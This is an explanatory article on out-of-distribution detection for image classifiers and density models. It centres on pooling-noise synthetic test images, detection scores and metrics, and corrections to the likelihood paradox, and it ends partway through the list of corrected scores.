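# Pooling-Noise Images as Synthetic Out-of-Distribution Tests for Image Classifiers and Density Models

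## What does an out-of-distribution test measure?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the kind of data a machine-learning model was trained on. To test a detection method, researchers give a trained model two sets of images, one similar to its training data and one different, and check how well a score computed from the model separates the two sets. The OOD images are usually photographs from another collection, but they can also be synthetic. Pooling-noise images are a simple synthetic type, patchworks of random colour made by averaging static over square blocks.

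Ordinary training assumes that test data comes from the same distribution as training data. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-set assumption in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Nobody can guarantee that it holds once a model is in use, which is why detection is needed. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these", so it gives a foreign image one of its existing labels, often with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%. They describe such failures as silent and give the example of a medical diagnosis model that confidently answers difficult cases it should have flagged for a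 human.

A detector is meant to flag inputs that don't come from the kind of data the model was trained on. It computes a score from the model and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to accept an input as in-distribution (ID), meaning that it does come from that kind of data. What follows a rejection depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) mentions asking a human to step in, steering towards a safe state, or making no prediction.

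### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

For a classifier, whether an image is OOD depends on the classifier's classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein count an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any of those classes, even in the background. A photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it is therefore ID for a classifier that has a class for oranges, even if the flying fox is the intended subject.

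A change in appearance alone does not make an image OOD in this sense. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. The pixels change a good deal but the labels keep their meaning, which is called covariate shift. Semantic shift is the arrival of new classes, and *COOkeD* (2025) reserves the term OOD for it, on the grounds that a classifier should label a familiar object correctly in unfamiliar light. The "full-spectrum" tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark, add covariate-shifted images to the set a detector should accept.

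A density model assigns a probability or probability density to each image, and it usually learns from unlabelled images. Here OOD means "not from the training distribution", so the night-time photograph is OOD. In real test sets, an image can be OOD in one sense but not the other. A photograph of a cat from one collection is ID for a classifier that learned cats from another, but OOD for a density model trained on that second collection. Blocks of random colour are OOD in both senses, which is part of their appeal as test images.

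Most of the experiments use a few public image sets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and TinyImageNet contains reduced-size images from 200 classes of the much larger ImageNet. ImageNet-1K, with 1,000 classes of everyday photographs, is the usual training set for large classifiers.

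### Scores from a classifier

A classifier with N classes ends in N numbers called logits, which can be written f₁(x) to f_N(x) for an image x. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$S_i(x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp f_j(x)}$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these N values. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline detector that accepts an image if the MSP is high and rejects it if the MSP is low. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the MSP is about 0.94. With logits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, it is about 0.40, not far above the minimum of one third.

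Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give the same MSP of 0.94 as logits of 4, 1 and 0. The MSP thus reflects how far one class leads the others, and an image can produce a clear leader without resembling any of the classes. Uncertainty about which label applies is therefore different from uncertainty about whether any label applies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with confidence.

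Li, Lu and colleagues still rate the MSP as highly competitive. Many newer methods are feature-based detectors, which use the classifier's internal representation of an image alongside or instead of its class scores. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found that a feature-based score from one family did best for six of eight classifiers on a hard new ImageNet test set.

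### Scores from a density model

A density model offers what looks like a more direct route. The score is the log-likelihood, log p(x), the logarithm of the probability or density that the model gives the image. If the model has learned the training distribution well, foreign images ought to get low values. (They often do not, and the failures have a pattern that pooling noise exposes.)

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and even a good model gives it a probability so small that researchers have to work with logarithms. They usually report the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values, in bits per dimension. A model that gave every possible 8-bit image the same probability would score exactly 8. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) reports a score of 3.35 on CIFAR-10 for the density model of the same name, which corresponds to a probability of roughly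 2⁻¹⁰³⁰⁰ for a typical test image.

An autoregressive density model treats an image as a sequence. It predicts a distribution for each pixel given all the pixels before it. The probability of the image is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), the sequence runs row by row, and within each pixel from red to green to blue. PixelCNN++, which appears in several later experiments, is also autoregressive.

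A normalizing flow takes another path. It maps the image x, through a chain of invertible steps, to a latent vector z with the same number of dimensions, and training shapes the map so that the latent vectors follow a simple distribution, typically a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Glow is a normalizing flow. The density of the image follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log \lvert \det J \rvert$$

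Here p(x) is the model's density at the image, and p(z) is the Gaussian density at the corresponding latent vector. J is the Jacobian of the map from x to z, the matrix of partial derivatives of every latent coordinate with respect to every pixel value. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which the map scales a tiny volume around x. For example, if z = 2x in one dimension, an interval of width 0.1 around x maps to an interval of width 0.2 around z. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z, and the second term accounts for this by adding log 2.

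For a CIFAR-10 image J has 3,072 rows and columns, and a general determinant of that size would be slow to compute. Flows avoid the cost by relying on steps with simple Jacobians, above all triangular ones, whose determinant is just the product of the diagonal entries. The log-determinants of the steps then add up. (Strictly, the formula gives a density over continuous values while pixels take whole numbers; Kingma and Dhariwal handle this by adding a little uniform noise to the pixels.)

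Flows are attractive for OOD detection because they give an exact likelihood. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) contrasts them with variational autoencoders, which typically provide only a lower bound on the likelihood, and generative adversarial networks, which provide no usable likelihood.

### Two ways to grade a score

Suppose a detector based on the MSP produces these ten scores, invented for the purpose. Higher means more ID-like.

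| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.60 |
| Five OOD images | 0.95, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD image gets a more OOD-like score than a random ID image, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves, but counting pairs is easier. The five ID and five OOD images here form 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.99 and 0.97 outscore all five OOD images, those at 0.92 and 0.85 outscore four each, and the one at 0.60 outscores three. So 21 of the 25 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

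The false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR at 95% TPR) uses a single threshold, set to accept 95% of the ID images. It is the share of OOD images that this threshold also accepts, so lower is better. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the five OOD images, with scores of 0.95 and 0.70, also pass, so the FPR is 40%.

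The second measure, the FPR at 95% TPR, depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images. If the score of 0.60 had been 0.50, the AUROC would fall only from 84% to 80%, but the FPR would rise from 40% to 60%. A high AUROC can also accompany a high FPR in real tests. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the MSP of a CIFAR-10 classifier against crops from TinyImageNet. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR at 95% TPR was 34.7%, so about one in three TinyImageNet crops was accepted as ID. Their refined score improved these figures to 99.1% and 4.3%.

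Neither measure depends on the absolute size of the scores. The digit classifier that gave noise an average probability of 91% still reached an AUROC of 90% on that noise, because it usually gave real digits even higher probabilities. A detector can therefore do well on a test even when the classifier it relies on is highly overconfident.

Papers differ on whether ID or OOD images count as positives, so readers should check the convention before comparing numbers. Liang, Li and Srikant count ID images as the positives. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, count OOD images as the positives, so a false positive is an ID image wrongly flagged. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the sign of the score is also flipped, but the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate can change. Taken literally, the 2026 paper's definition gives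 the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones, which is 60% instead of 40% for the ten scores above. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, mixes the two conventions. It counts OOD images as the positives but sets the threshold so that the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly.

### When the score points the wrong way

An AUROC well below 50% means that the score separates the sets to some extent but ranks them in the wrong order. In an invented example, five ID images have log-likelihoods per dimension of −3.1, −3.3, −3.5, −3.8 and −4.2, and five OOD images have −0.5, −0.9, −1.2, −1.6 and −3.2. The ID image has the higher likelihood, as expected, in only one of the 25 pairs (−3.1 against −3.2), so the AUROC is 4%. A threshold that accepts all the ID images also accepts all the OOD images. But the sets hardly overlap, and reversing the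 sign of the score raises the AUROC to 96%.

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and treated low likelihood as evidence that an image was out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 8.3% for SVHN, 2.4% for images of a single colour, and 100% for uniform random noise. Treating high likelihood as the evidence instead would raise the first two above 90% but reduce the AUROC for noise to 0%.

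A score with an AUROC of 50% can still contain information about which images are OOD. If half the OOD images score above every ID image and the other half score below every ID image, the AUROC is exactly 50%, but two thresholds would separate the sets perfectly.

### Foreign compared with what?

All of these figures depend on the choice of OOD set. Paplhám and colleagues treat detection as a two-class problem and apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the best possible score is the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at the input. A detector trained only on ID data has no access to the OOD density. A density model estimates the ID density, but Li and colleagues object that in general this provides no information about the ratio.

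In their one-dimensional example, the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the correct ID density as the score gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A wrong model whose mean lies far to the left gives 92.1%, the best any score can do here, because its likelihood falls from left to right and the OOD data happen to lie on the right. If the OOD mean is −2 instead, the wrong model drops to 7.9% while the correct one stays at 85.5%. A high AUROC on one OOD set can therefore be luck, which is a good reason to test on several sets that differ in known ways.

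The spread is just as wide with real images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested one strong ImageNet-1K classifier on 15 OOD sets and picked the best of 21 detectors for each set. The FPR at 95% TPR ranged from 1.2% on photographs of plants to 65.0% on their own set of images that ImageNet's makers had mistakenly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. Sampling error explains little of that gap. The standard error of a measured FPR is at most 1/(2√n) for n OOD images, or just under 2 percentage points for the 655 images in their set. For the five invented images above, it could be as high as 22 points.

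## How are pooling-noise images and other synthetic test images made?

Serrà and colleagues introduced pooling noise to test whether an image's complexity affects the likelihood a density model gives it. Their model had given higher likelihoods to existing image collections that looked simpler, but those collections also differed in subject, colour and much else. By averaging noise, they could produce a series of images and lower the complexity in steps. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, adopted the method, gave the images their name and used them as OOD test sets.

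### Averaging and enlarging

For a colour image of 32×32 pixels, the steps are:

1. Draw 3,072 independent random numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each number is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 255.
2. Choose a pooling size κ, cut each colour channel into squares of κ×κ pixels and compute the average of each square. The result is a small image with 32/κ pixels on each side.
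3. Enlarge the small image to 32×32 by nearest-neighbour upsampling, which turns each of its pixels into a κ×κ square of a single colour.

Here is the procedure for one channel of a 4×4 image, with κ = 2 and invented noise values:

$$\begin{pmatrix}200&40&10&90\\120&80&250&50\\30&170&60&220\\210&150&140&100\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}110&100\\140&130\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}110&110&100&100\\110&110&100&100\\140&140&130&130\\140&140&130&130\end{pmatrix}$$

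Averaging narrows the range of values from 10–250 to 100–140 because high and low values in the same square largely cancel out. This effect is stronger with larger squares.

Serrà and colleagues used pooling sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Osada and colleagues used the same six for 32×32 images and labelled the resulting sets Noise-1 to Noise-32. They write that they "resize" the averaged images but don't name an interpolation method. Nearest-neighbour upsampling is more likely, since they say they follow the earlier method. It gives flat squares with sharp edges, whereas bilinear interpolation, a common alternative, would blend neighbouring averages into soft gradients. The choice affects only Noise-2 to Noise-16.

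Osada and colleagues also do not explain how they pooled noise for larger images when the pooling size does not divide the image width. They tested a model trained on ImageNet photographs of 224×224 pixels, with pooling sizes up to 224. The sizes 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 all divide 224, but 64 and 128 do not, so anyone reproducing those two sets has to guess how to treat the remainder. Pooling functions in common software drop incomplete squares by default. Noise-64 would then be a 3×3 grid of colours computed from only part of the noise, and Noise-128 would be a single flat colour, like Noise-224. If the software kept the incomplete squares, the grids would be 4×4 and 2×2, and the incomplete squares would vary more than the others because they average fewer values.

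### What the pooling size changes

An integer drawn uniformly from 0 to 255 has a variance of (256² − 1)/12, or about 5,461, and a standard deviation of about 73.9 grey levels. Averaging κ² independent numbers divides the variance by κ² and the standard deviation by κ. Each channel of a 32×32 image has (32/κ)² squares, so the three channels together contain 3 × (32/κ)² independent values.

Entropy measures, in bits, how much random choice goes into an image. A raw noise value with 256 equally likely levels has an entropy of log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The averages follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution instead. If the program rounds them to whole grey levels, the entropy of each average is close to the standard formula for a Gaussian:

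$$H \approx \log_2\!\left(\sqrt{2\pi e}\times\frac{73.9}{\kappa}\right)$$

The square root is about 4.13. For κ = 8 the standard deviation is 9.24, so H ≈ log₂(38.2) ≈ 5.25 bits. An image has 48 such values, so its entropy is about 252 bits, or 0.082 bits for each of its 3,072 dimensions.

| κ | Squares per channel | Independent values | Standard deviation (grey levels) | Bits per independent value | Bits per image | Bits per dimension |
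|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 3,072 | 73.9 | 8.00 | 24,576 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 16×16 | 768 | 37.0 | 7.25 | 5,570 | 1.81 |
| 4 | 8×8 | 192 | 18.5 | 6.25 | 1,201 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 4×4 | 48 | 9.2 | 5.25 | 252 | 0.082 |
| 16 | 2×2 | 12 | 4.6 | 4.25 | 51 | 0.017 |
| 32 | 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 3.25 | 10 | 0.0032 |

Pooling removes contrast along with detail, as the standard deviation column shows, although the series is usually described only as running from static to flat colour. A Noise-16 image consists of four nearly grey squares, and a Noise-32 image is a single flat colour very close to mid-grey. In about nine out of ten Noise-32 images, all three channels lie within 5 levels of the midpoint, 127.5. A flat colour chosen uniformly at random meets that condition about once in 17,000 draws.

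Serrà and colleagues also built a set of these random flat-colour images, called Constant. For each image, they drew one value from 0 to 255 per channel and repeated it across all pixels. Constant and Noise-32 both contain only flat images, but Constant covers the full range of colours, while Noise-32 covers only those near mid-grey. Results on one set therefore may not hold for the other.

The narrow range also means that the sets contain many repeats. If values are rounded to whole grey levels, about one in 550 pairs of Noise-32 images is identical. Osada and colleagues tested with 1,024 OOD images at a time, and a draw of 1,024 Noise-32 images would contain only about 550 different ones. Noise-224 has a standard deviation of 73.9/224, or 0.33 grey levels, so after rounding almost every channel value is 127 or 128. More than 99% of Noise-224 images would therefore show one of eight colours,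 which a person could not tell apart. A detector's AUROC on Noise-224 then reflects its response to eight nearly identical inputs, however many images the set contains.

(If the program keeps fractional values, exact repeats become rare, but the images are just as close together.)

Serrà and colleagues infer that complexity plays a major role in likelihood from the fact that only the pooling factor differs between their sets. The premise is right about the procedure, but this one setting changes several properties of the image at once:

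- The squares get larger, so there are fewer independent values and fewer edges. In Noise-1 every pair of horizontal neighbours is independent. In Noise-8 only 3 of the 31 pairs in a row straddle an edge.
- The steps at the remaining edges get smaller. The typical difference between two independent neighbours falls from about 105 grey levels in Noise-1 to 13 in Noise-8.
- Strong colours disappear. Raw noise contains pure reds and near-blacks, whereas a Noise-8 image has hardly any value below 100 or above 155.

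Only the average brightness stays the same across the series. A rise in likelihood from Noise-1 to Noise-32 could therefore come from larger squares, weaker edges, the drift towards grey, or some mixture. The drift towards grey can't be the whole explanation, because the same model also gave high likelihoods to Constant, whose colours are far from grey. Even so, the series alone isn't enough to determine how much each change contributes.

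A small change to the recipe would separate detail from contrast. One can draw a small noise image, with 32/κ pixels on each side, and enlarge it directly instead of averaging a large one. Every square then has a colour from the full range, the standard deviation stays at 73.9 throughout, and the last set in the series is exactly Constant. The entropy falls as 8/κ², to 2 bits per dimension at κ = 2 and 0.0078 at κ = 32. These figures are not far above those in the table, so entropy depends mostly on the number of independent values and very little on the loss of contrast. In the averaged series, contrast shrinks by a factor of 32 between Noise-1 and Noise-32, but each remaining value loses less than 5 of its 8 bits. A plot of likelihood against complexity would not reveal the difference between the averaged and enlarged series.

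### Measuring image complexity

Entropy belongs to the process that generates a set of images. For a single image, such as a photograph from an unknown process, researchers use the length of a compressed file instead. Osada and colleagues define the complexity of an image x with d pixel values, each an integer from 0 to 255, as

$$C(x) = \frac{L(x)}{d}$$

where L(x) is the number of bits that a lossless compression program needs for the image. Lossless means that the original can be recovered exactly. If a 32×32 colour image compresses to 1,200 bytes, or 9,600 bits, its complexity is 9,600/3,072 ≈ 3.1 bits per dimension.

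Serrà and colleagues use the same measure and present it as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the image. No algorithm can compute that length in general. But a compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the image, so the compressed length plus the fixed length of the decompressor is an upper bound.

The bound can be very loose, for example for computer-made noise. A noise image usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking values. The generator and seed together form a short program, so the image has low Kolmogorov complexity. No ordinary compressor will find that program, so the file stays at about 8 bits per dimension. This failure is convenient for OOD detection, where the visible regularity of an image matters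 and not how it was made.

The choice of compressor also affects the result. Serrà and colleagues tried PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, a newer format. They also tried taking the shortest of several compressed versions, which made no clear difference because the FLIF version was nearly always the shortest. Osada and colleagues used JPEG2000 throughout. No lossless compressor can use fewer bits per image, on average, than the entropy of the set of images, so the last column of the table is a lower bound on the average complexity of each kind of pooling noise. How close a compressor gets to that bound depends on whether it exploits the repeated pixels. PNG looks for repeated strings of data, so it can exploit the fact that every second row of a Noise-2 image is a copy of the row above. JPEG2000 splits an image into coarse and fine variation, which may not capture exact copies as well.

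File headers, which store information such as the image size, can dominate the measurement for simple images. A 100-byte header would add 0.26 bits per dimension to a 32×32 image, about 80 times the entropy of Noise-32. Serrà and colleagues therefore exclude headers from the count.

### Noise, flat colours and stripes

Other synthetic test images vary detail, contrast and colour in different combinations. The oldest and simplest kind is independent noise, which has no spatial structure. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 images of uniform noise, equivalent to Noise-1, and 10,000 of Gaussian noise. For the Gaussian images, they drew each channel value from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and clipped it to the range from 0 to 1. Because the standard deviation is as large as the whole range, about 62% of the values fall outside it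 and are clipped to exactly 0 or 1, so the images consist largely of fully saturated specks.

Other work defines "Gaussian noise" differently. The default in pytorch-ood, a software library for OOD detection, is a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 128 on the scale from 0 to 255 (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.noise*), so only about 32% of the values end up at 0 or 255. (The documentation labels the second setting σ², but the code uses it as a standard deviation.) Bitterwolf and colleagues pick a different standard deviation for each image, from 0.05 to 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. Their strongest noise matches the library's, while their weakest is a faint grain on mid-grey, with a standard deviation of about 13 levels out of 255, compared with about 110 for the clipped noise of Liang and colleagues. Images that two papers both call "Gaussian noise" can therefore differ more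 than eightfold in contrast.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' recipe belongs to a collection of 17 OOD unit tests, which are sets of simple synthetic images that a good detector should reject. Each set has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from random ImageNet photographs. One set is Rademacher noise, in which every channel value is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has the highest possible contrast and looks at least as busy as uniform noise, but its entropy per dimension is lower than that of Noise-2 because each value carries only 1 bit.

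For coarser structure, many researchers smooth noise with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) uses such images to train and test classifiers. Half start as uniform noise and half as training photographs with their pixels in random order, which keeps the colours but destroys the picture. The filter has a standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. On its own, it would reduce the contrast of uniform noise from 74 grey levels to between 21 and 8, about as much as pooling with κ between 3.5 and 9. A further step therefore stretches each image's values to fill the range from 0 to 1 again. Apart from having squares instead of soft blobs, pooling noise differs mainly in lacking this step.

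The same stretching would not work for the whole pooling series. A Noise-32 image has only three distinct values, so stretching would set the lowest channel to 0 and the highest to 255, giving every image a fully saturated colour.

Bitterwolf and colleagues smooth their noise far more heavily, with filters of 10 to 85 pixels, because ImageNet photographs are larger. At 85 pixels, the filter leaves a standard deviation of about a quarter of a grey level, so without stretching the image would be practically flat grey. They restore the contrast in three ways. "Smooth noise" stretches all channels together, and "smooth noise+" stretches each channel separately. "Smooth color" starts from a random colour and scales the noise so that the middle 95% of each channel lies within a chosen distance of that colour, between 0.1 and 0.3. Unlike the pooling series, this last method sets colour, contrast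 and smoothness separately.

Another set, called blobs, has hard edges like pooling noise but irregular shapes. The program sets each channel value to 1 with 70% probability and to 0 otherwise, applies a filter of 1.5 to 4 pixels, and then sets every value below 0.75 to 0.

The simplest unit tests contain no noise. One set is entirely black and another entirely white, so their 400 images differ only in size and format. A third contains random shades of grey, and a fourth, called monochrome, contains random flat colours and is the counterpart of Constant. Other sets contain stripes. Tricolour images have three equal stripes in random colours, while images in the horizontal and vertical stripe sets have between 4 and 20 stripes. In the "primary tricolour" set, each channel of each stripe is either 0 or 1, so an image has 10 bits, nine for the colours and one for the direction of the stripes.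 A Noise-32 image on the 32×32 scale also has about 10 bits, so the two are hard to distinguish by complexity alone, even though one has brightly coloured stripes and the other looks like a grey square. Bitterwolf and colleagues keep even similar-looking sets separate because some detectors reject most flat colours but accept black, which a camera with a covered lens could easily produce.

Unlike all of these images, adversarial noise depends on the model under test. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* describes a search that starts from a smoothed noise image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the classifier's confidence. Each channel value can change by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (76 grey levels), and the test version of the search takes 200 steps. The result still looks like noise to a person. This is a harder test than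 a random sample because it searches for any image near the starting noise that the classifier labels with high confidence.

### Altered photographs

Test images can also be made by altering photographs. Osada and colleagues create "manipulated CIFAR-10" from 1,024 random images in the CIFAR-10 test set. To make an image simpler, they apply the pooling procedure to the photograph itself and label the result Pool-2, Pool-4 and so on. To make it more complex, they add weak noise, between −0.2 and 0.2, to randomly placed patches of 4×4 pixels. Noise-4-8 is a photograph with eight such patches. The label is easy to confuse with Noise-4, which is pure pooling noise. Each patch covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels, so 16 patches affect a quarter of the picture, or less if they overlap.

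Pooling treats photographs more gently than noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and the average of similar values is not much different from any one of them. If all pixels have the same variance and two pixels in the same square have an average correlation of ρ, the standard deviation after pooling is the original one multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right)\rho}$$

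For independent noise, ρ is 0 and the factor is 1/κ, as before. With κ = 4 and a correlation of 0.8, for example, the factor is 0.90, so a photograph keeps 90% of its contrast, compared with 25% for noise. A white aeroplane against a blue sky becomes a few whitish squares among blue ones. Because pooling removes detail from photographs but much less contrast than it removes from noise, pooled photographs are a useful check on the pooling-noise series. If a model responds to both series in the same way, the drift towards grey is probably not the main cause of that response.

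Whether a pooled photograph is still ID depends on which meaning of OOD applies. Even a Pool-2 photograph is OOD for a density model, since CIFAR-10 photographs aren't made of single-colour 2×2 squares. For a classifier, a pooled photograph is still ID if the object remains recognisable. Pool-2 leaves a CIFAR-10 photograph with 16×16 distinct pixels, which is often enough to recognise a horse, while Pool-16 leaves only four coloured squares. The horse becomes unrecognisable somewhere between the two, but no formula gives the exact point because it depends on the picture and the viewer.

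An image's origin doesn't determine whether it is OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues include ImageNet photographs with shuffled pixels among their unit tests because nothing recognisable remains, although every pixel comes from an ID image. By their definition, a convincing generated picture of a goldfish is ID for a classifier with a goldfish class. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2024) instead counts such pictures as a distribution shift that a method should detect. Its benchmark BROAD, built around ImageNet-1K, includes pictures from two image generators that were prompted or conditioned to show ImageNet classes.

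BROAD also contains ordinary photographs with four kinds of corruption: defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and a change in brightness. All are at the highest of five strengths, where Guille-Escuret and colleagues expect classifiers to struggle. They evaluate detectors on these images in two ways. In the first, every corrupted photograph counts as OOD, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly. In the second, the detector only has to separate corrupted photographs that the classifier gets wrong from clean ones that it gets right. The second approach avoids having to decide when a corrupted photograph no longer belongs to its original class, but it means that different classifiers are tested on different sets of images. Detection methods ranked much the same under both definitions.

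Osada and colleagues did not need to settle whether pooled photographs count as OOD, because they used manipulated CIFAR-10 images only to study how a model responds to complexity. Their OOD test sets were pooling noise and unaltered images from other collections. Before using pooled photographs as OOD images for a classifier, researchers would have to test whether people can still recognise the object at each pooling size. Pooling noise doesn't need this check because it never contained an object.

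## How do likelihood-based detectors score pooling noise?

In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues reported that density models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's photographs. Other groups have repeated the result. Serrà and colleagues got an AUROC of 8.3% for SVHN from the likelihoods of both Glow and PixelCNN++. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection via Entropy Manipulation*, got 2.6% from ResFlow, a normalizing flow like Glow. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, got 10.5% from a continuous flow, which carries an image to its latent vector by solving a differential equation.

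The failure occurs in only one direction. When the model trains on SVHN and CIFAR-10 is the OOD set, Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 99.7%, and Bomatter and colleagues measured 98.0%. SVHN images therefore get the higher likelihood whichever of the two sets the model was trained on. This suggests that some property of the images, apart from how familiar they are, affects the likelihood.

### Likelihood along the pooling series

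Serrà and colleagues started by scoring 12 image sets, all at 32×32 pixels, with models trained on CIFAR-10. PixelCNN++ gave the highest average log-likelihood, −0.25 per dimension, to Constant, the set of random flat colours. MNIST's handwritten digits came to −0.55, SVHN to −1.19, CIFAR-10's test photographs to −2.21, TinyImageNet to −2.51 and raw noise to −8.22. The order looks a lot like an order of visual complexity. (The paper gives the unit as bits, but 2.21 would be far better than the 2.92 bits per dimension usually quoted for PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10, so these may be natural logarithms. The ranking is the same either way.)

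Pooling noise was their controlled version of this comparison. They passed the six sets, from κ = 1 to κ = 32, through a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, and the log-likelihood rose step by step as the squares grew. PixelCNN++ behaved similarly. They plot the result and give AUROCs only for the two ends, the 100% for raw noise and the 2.4% for Constant already mentioned (0.6% with PixelCNN++). Constant is only a rough substitute for Noise-32, but somewhere along the series the same score must go from perfect detection to almost always ranking the images the wrong way round.

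They also measured how strongly likelihood correlates with compressed size across all 12 sets. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. A correlation of −0.94 means that compressed size accounts for about 88% of the variance in likelihood. The correlation was weaker, between −0.75 and −0.78, for models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

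From this, Serrà and colleagues infer that compressed size alone would perform about the same as likelihood at detecting OOD images. Their figures support that for simple images but less so for photographs. When a larger PNG file counts as evidence of OOD, compressed size gives an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, compared with 8.3% for Glow's likelihood. The gap is wider on CelebA (41.4% compared with 62.1%) and on a set of traffic signs (35.6% compared with 60.9%). A correlation across images ranging from flat colour to static is bound to be strong, and it can hide considerable variation among images of intermediate complexity.

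Likelihood can also vary widely among flat colours. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) compared PNG size with log-likelihood under a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10. The flat images all compressed to nearly the same length, but their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0, depending on the colour. The lower figure is about −6.5 per dimension, well below the average for CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUROC of 0.6% on Serrà and colleagues' Constant set implies that such low-likelihood colours were rare in that set or that their model treated them differently. Noise-32 contains only near-greys, so it would not help find these colours. *Shaken, and Stirred* also found the reverse pattern in images made of repeating colour sequences, which varied a hundredfold in compressed length with little change in likelihood.

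### Six corrections

Osada and colleagues tested six corrected scores on graded pooling noise, one of them their own.

**Complexity correction.** Serrà and colleagues subtract the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d} - C(x)$$

A high S means the image is OOD. The compressor serves as a second, general-purpose density model, because a file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ. S is the number of extra bits per dimension that the trained model needs compared with the compressor. Suppose a photograph takes 3.3 bits per dimension under the trained model and 4.5 under the compressor, a flat colour takes 0.3 and 0.01, and raw noise takes 8.4 and 8.0 (all invented figures). The scores are −1.2, +0.29 and +0.4. The flat colour and the noise both score higher than the photograph, although the trained model gives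 the flat colour the highest likelihood of the three and the noise the lowest. Osada and colleagues use the same score with the sign flipped, log p(x) + C(x), and JPEG2000 as the compressor.

**Latent typicality test.** The density of a flow's latent Gaussian peaks at the origin, but almost no draws land there. Nearly all have a length close to √d, which is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image, give or take about 0.7. This thin shell is the typical set, and the test measures the distance from it:

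$$S(x) = \bigl|\,\lVert z\rVert - \sqrt{d}\,\bigr|$$

An image can therefore fail by having a latent vector that is too short as well as one that is too long.

The **background-model ratio** scores an image x as log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is a second flow trained on the same photographs with random noise added. A low score indicates that the image is OOD. The subtraction should cancel anything that raises the likelihood of simple images in both models, leaving what is specific to the training set.

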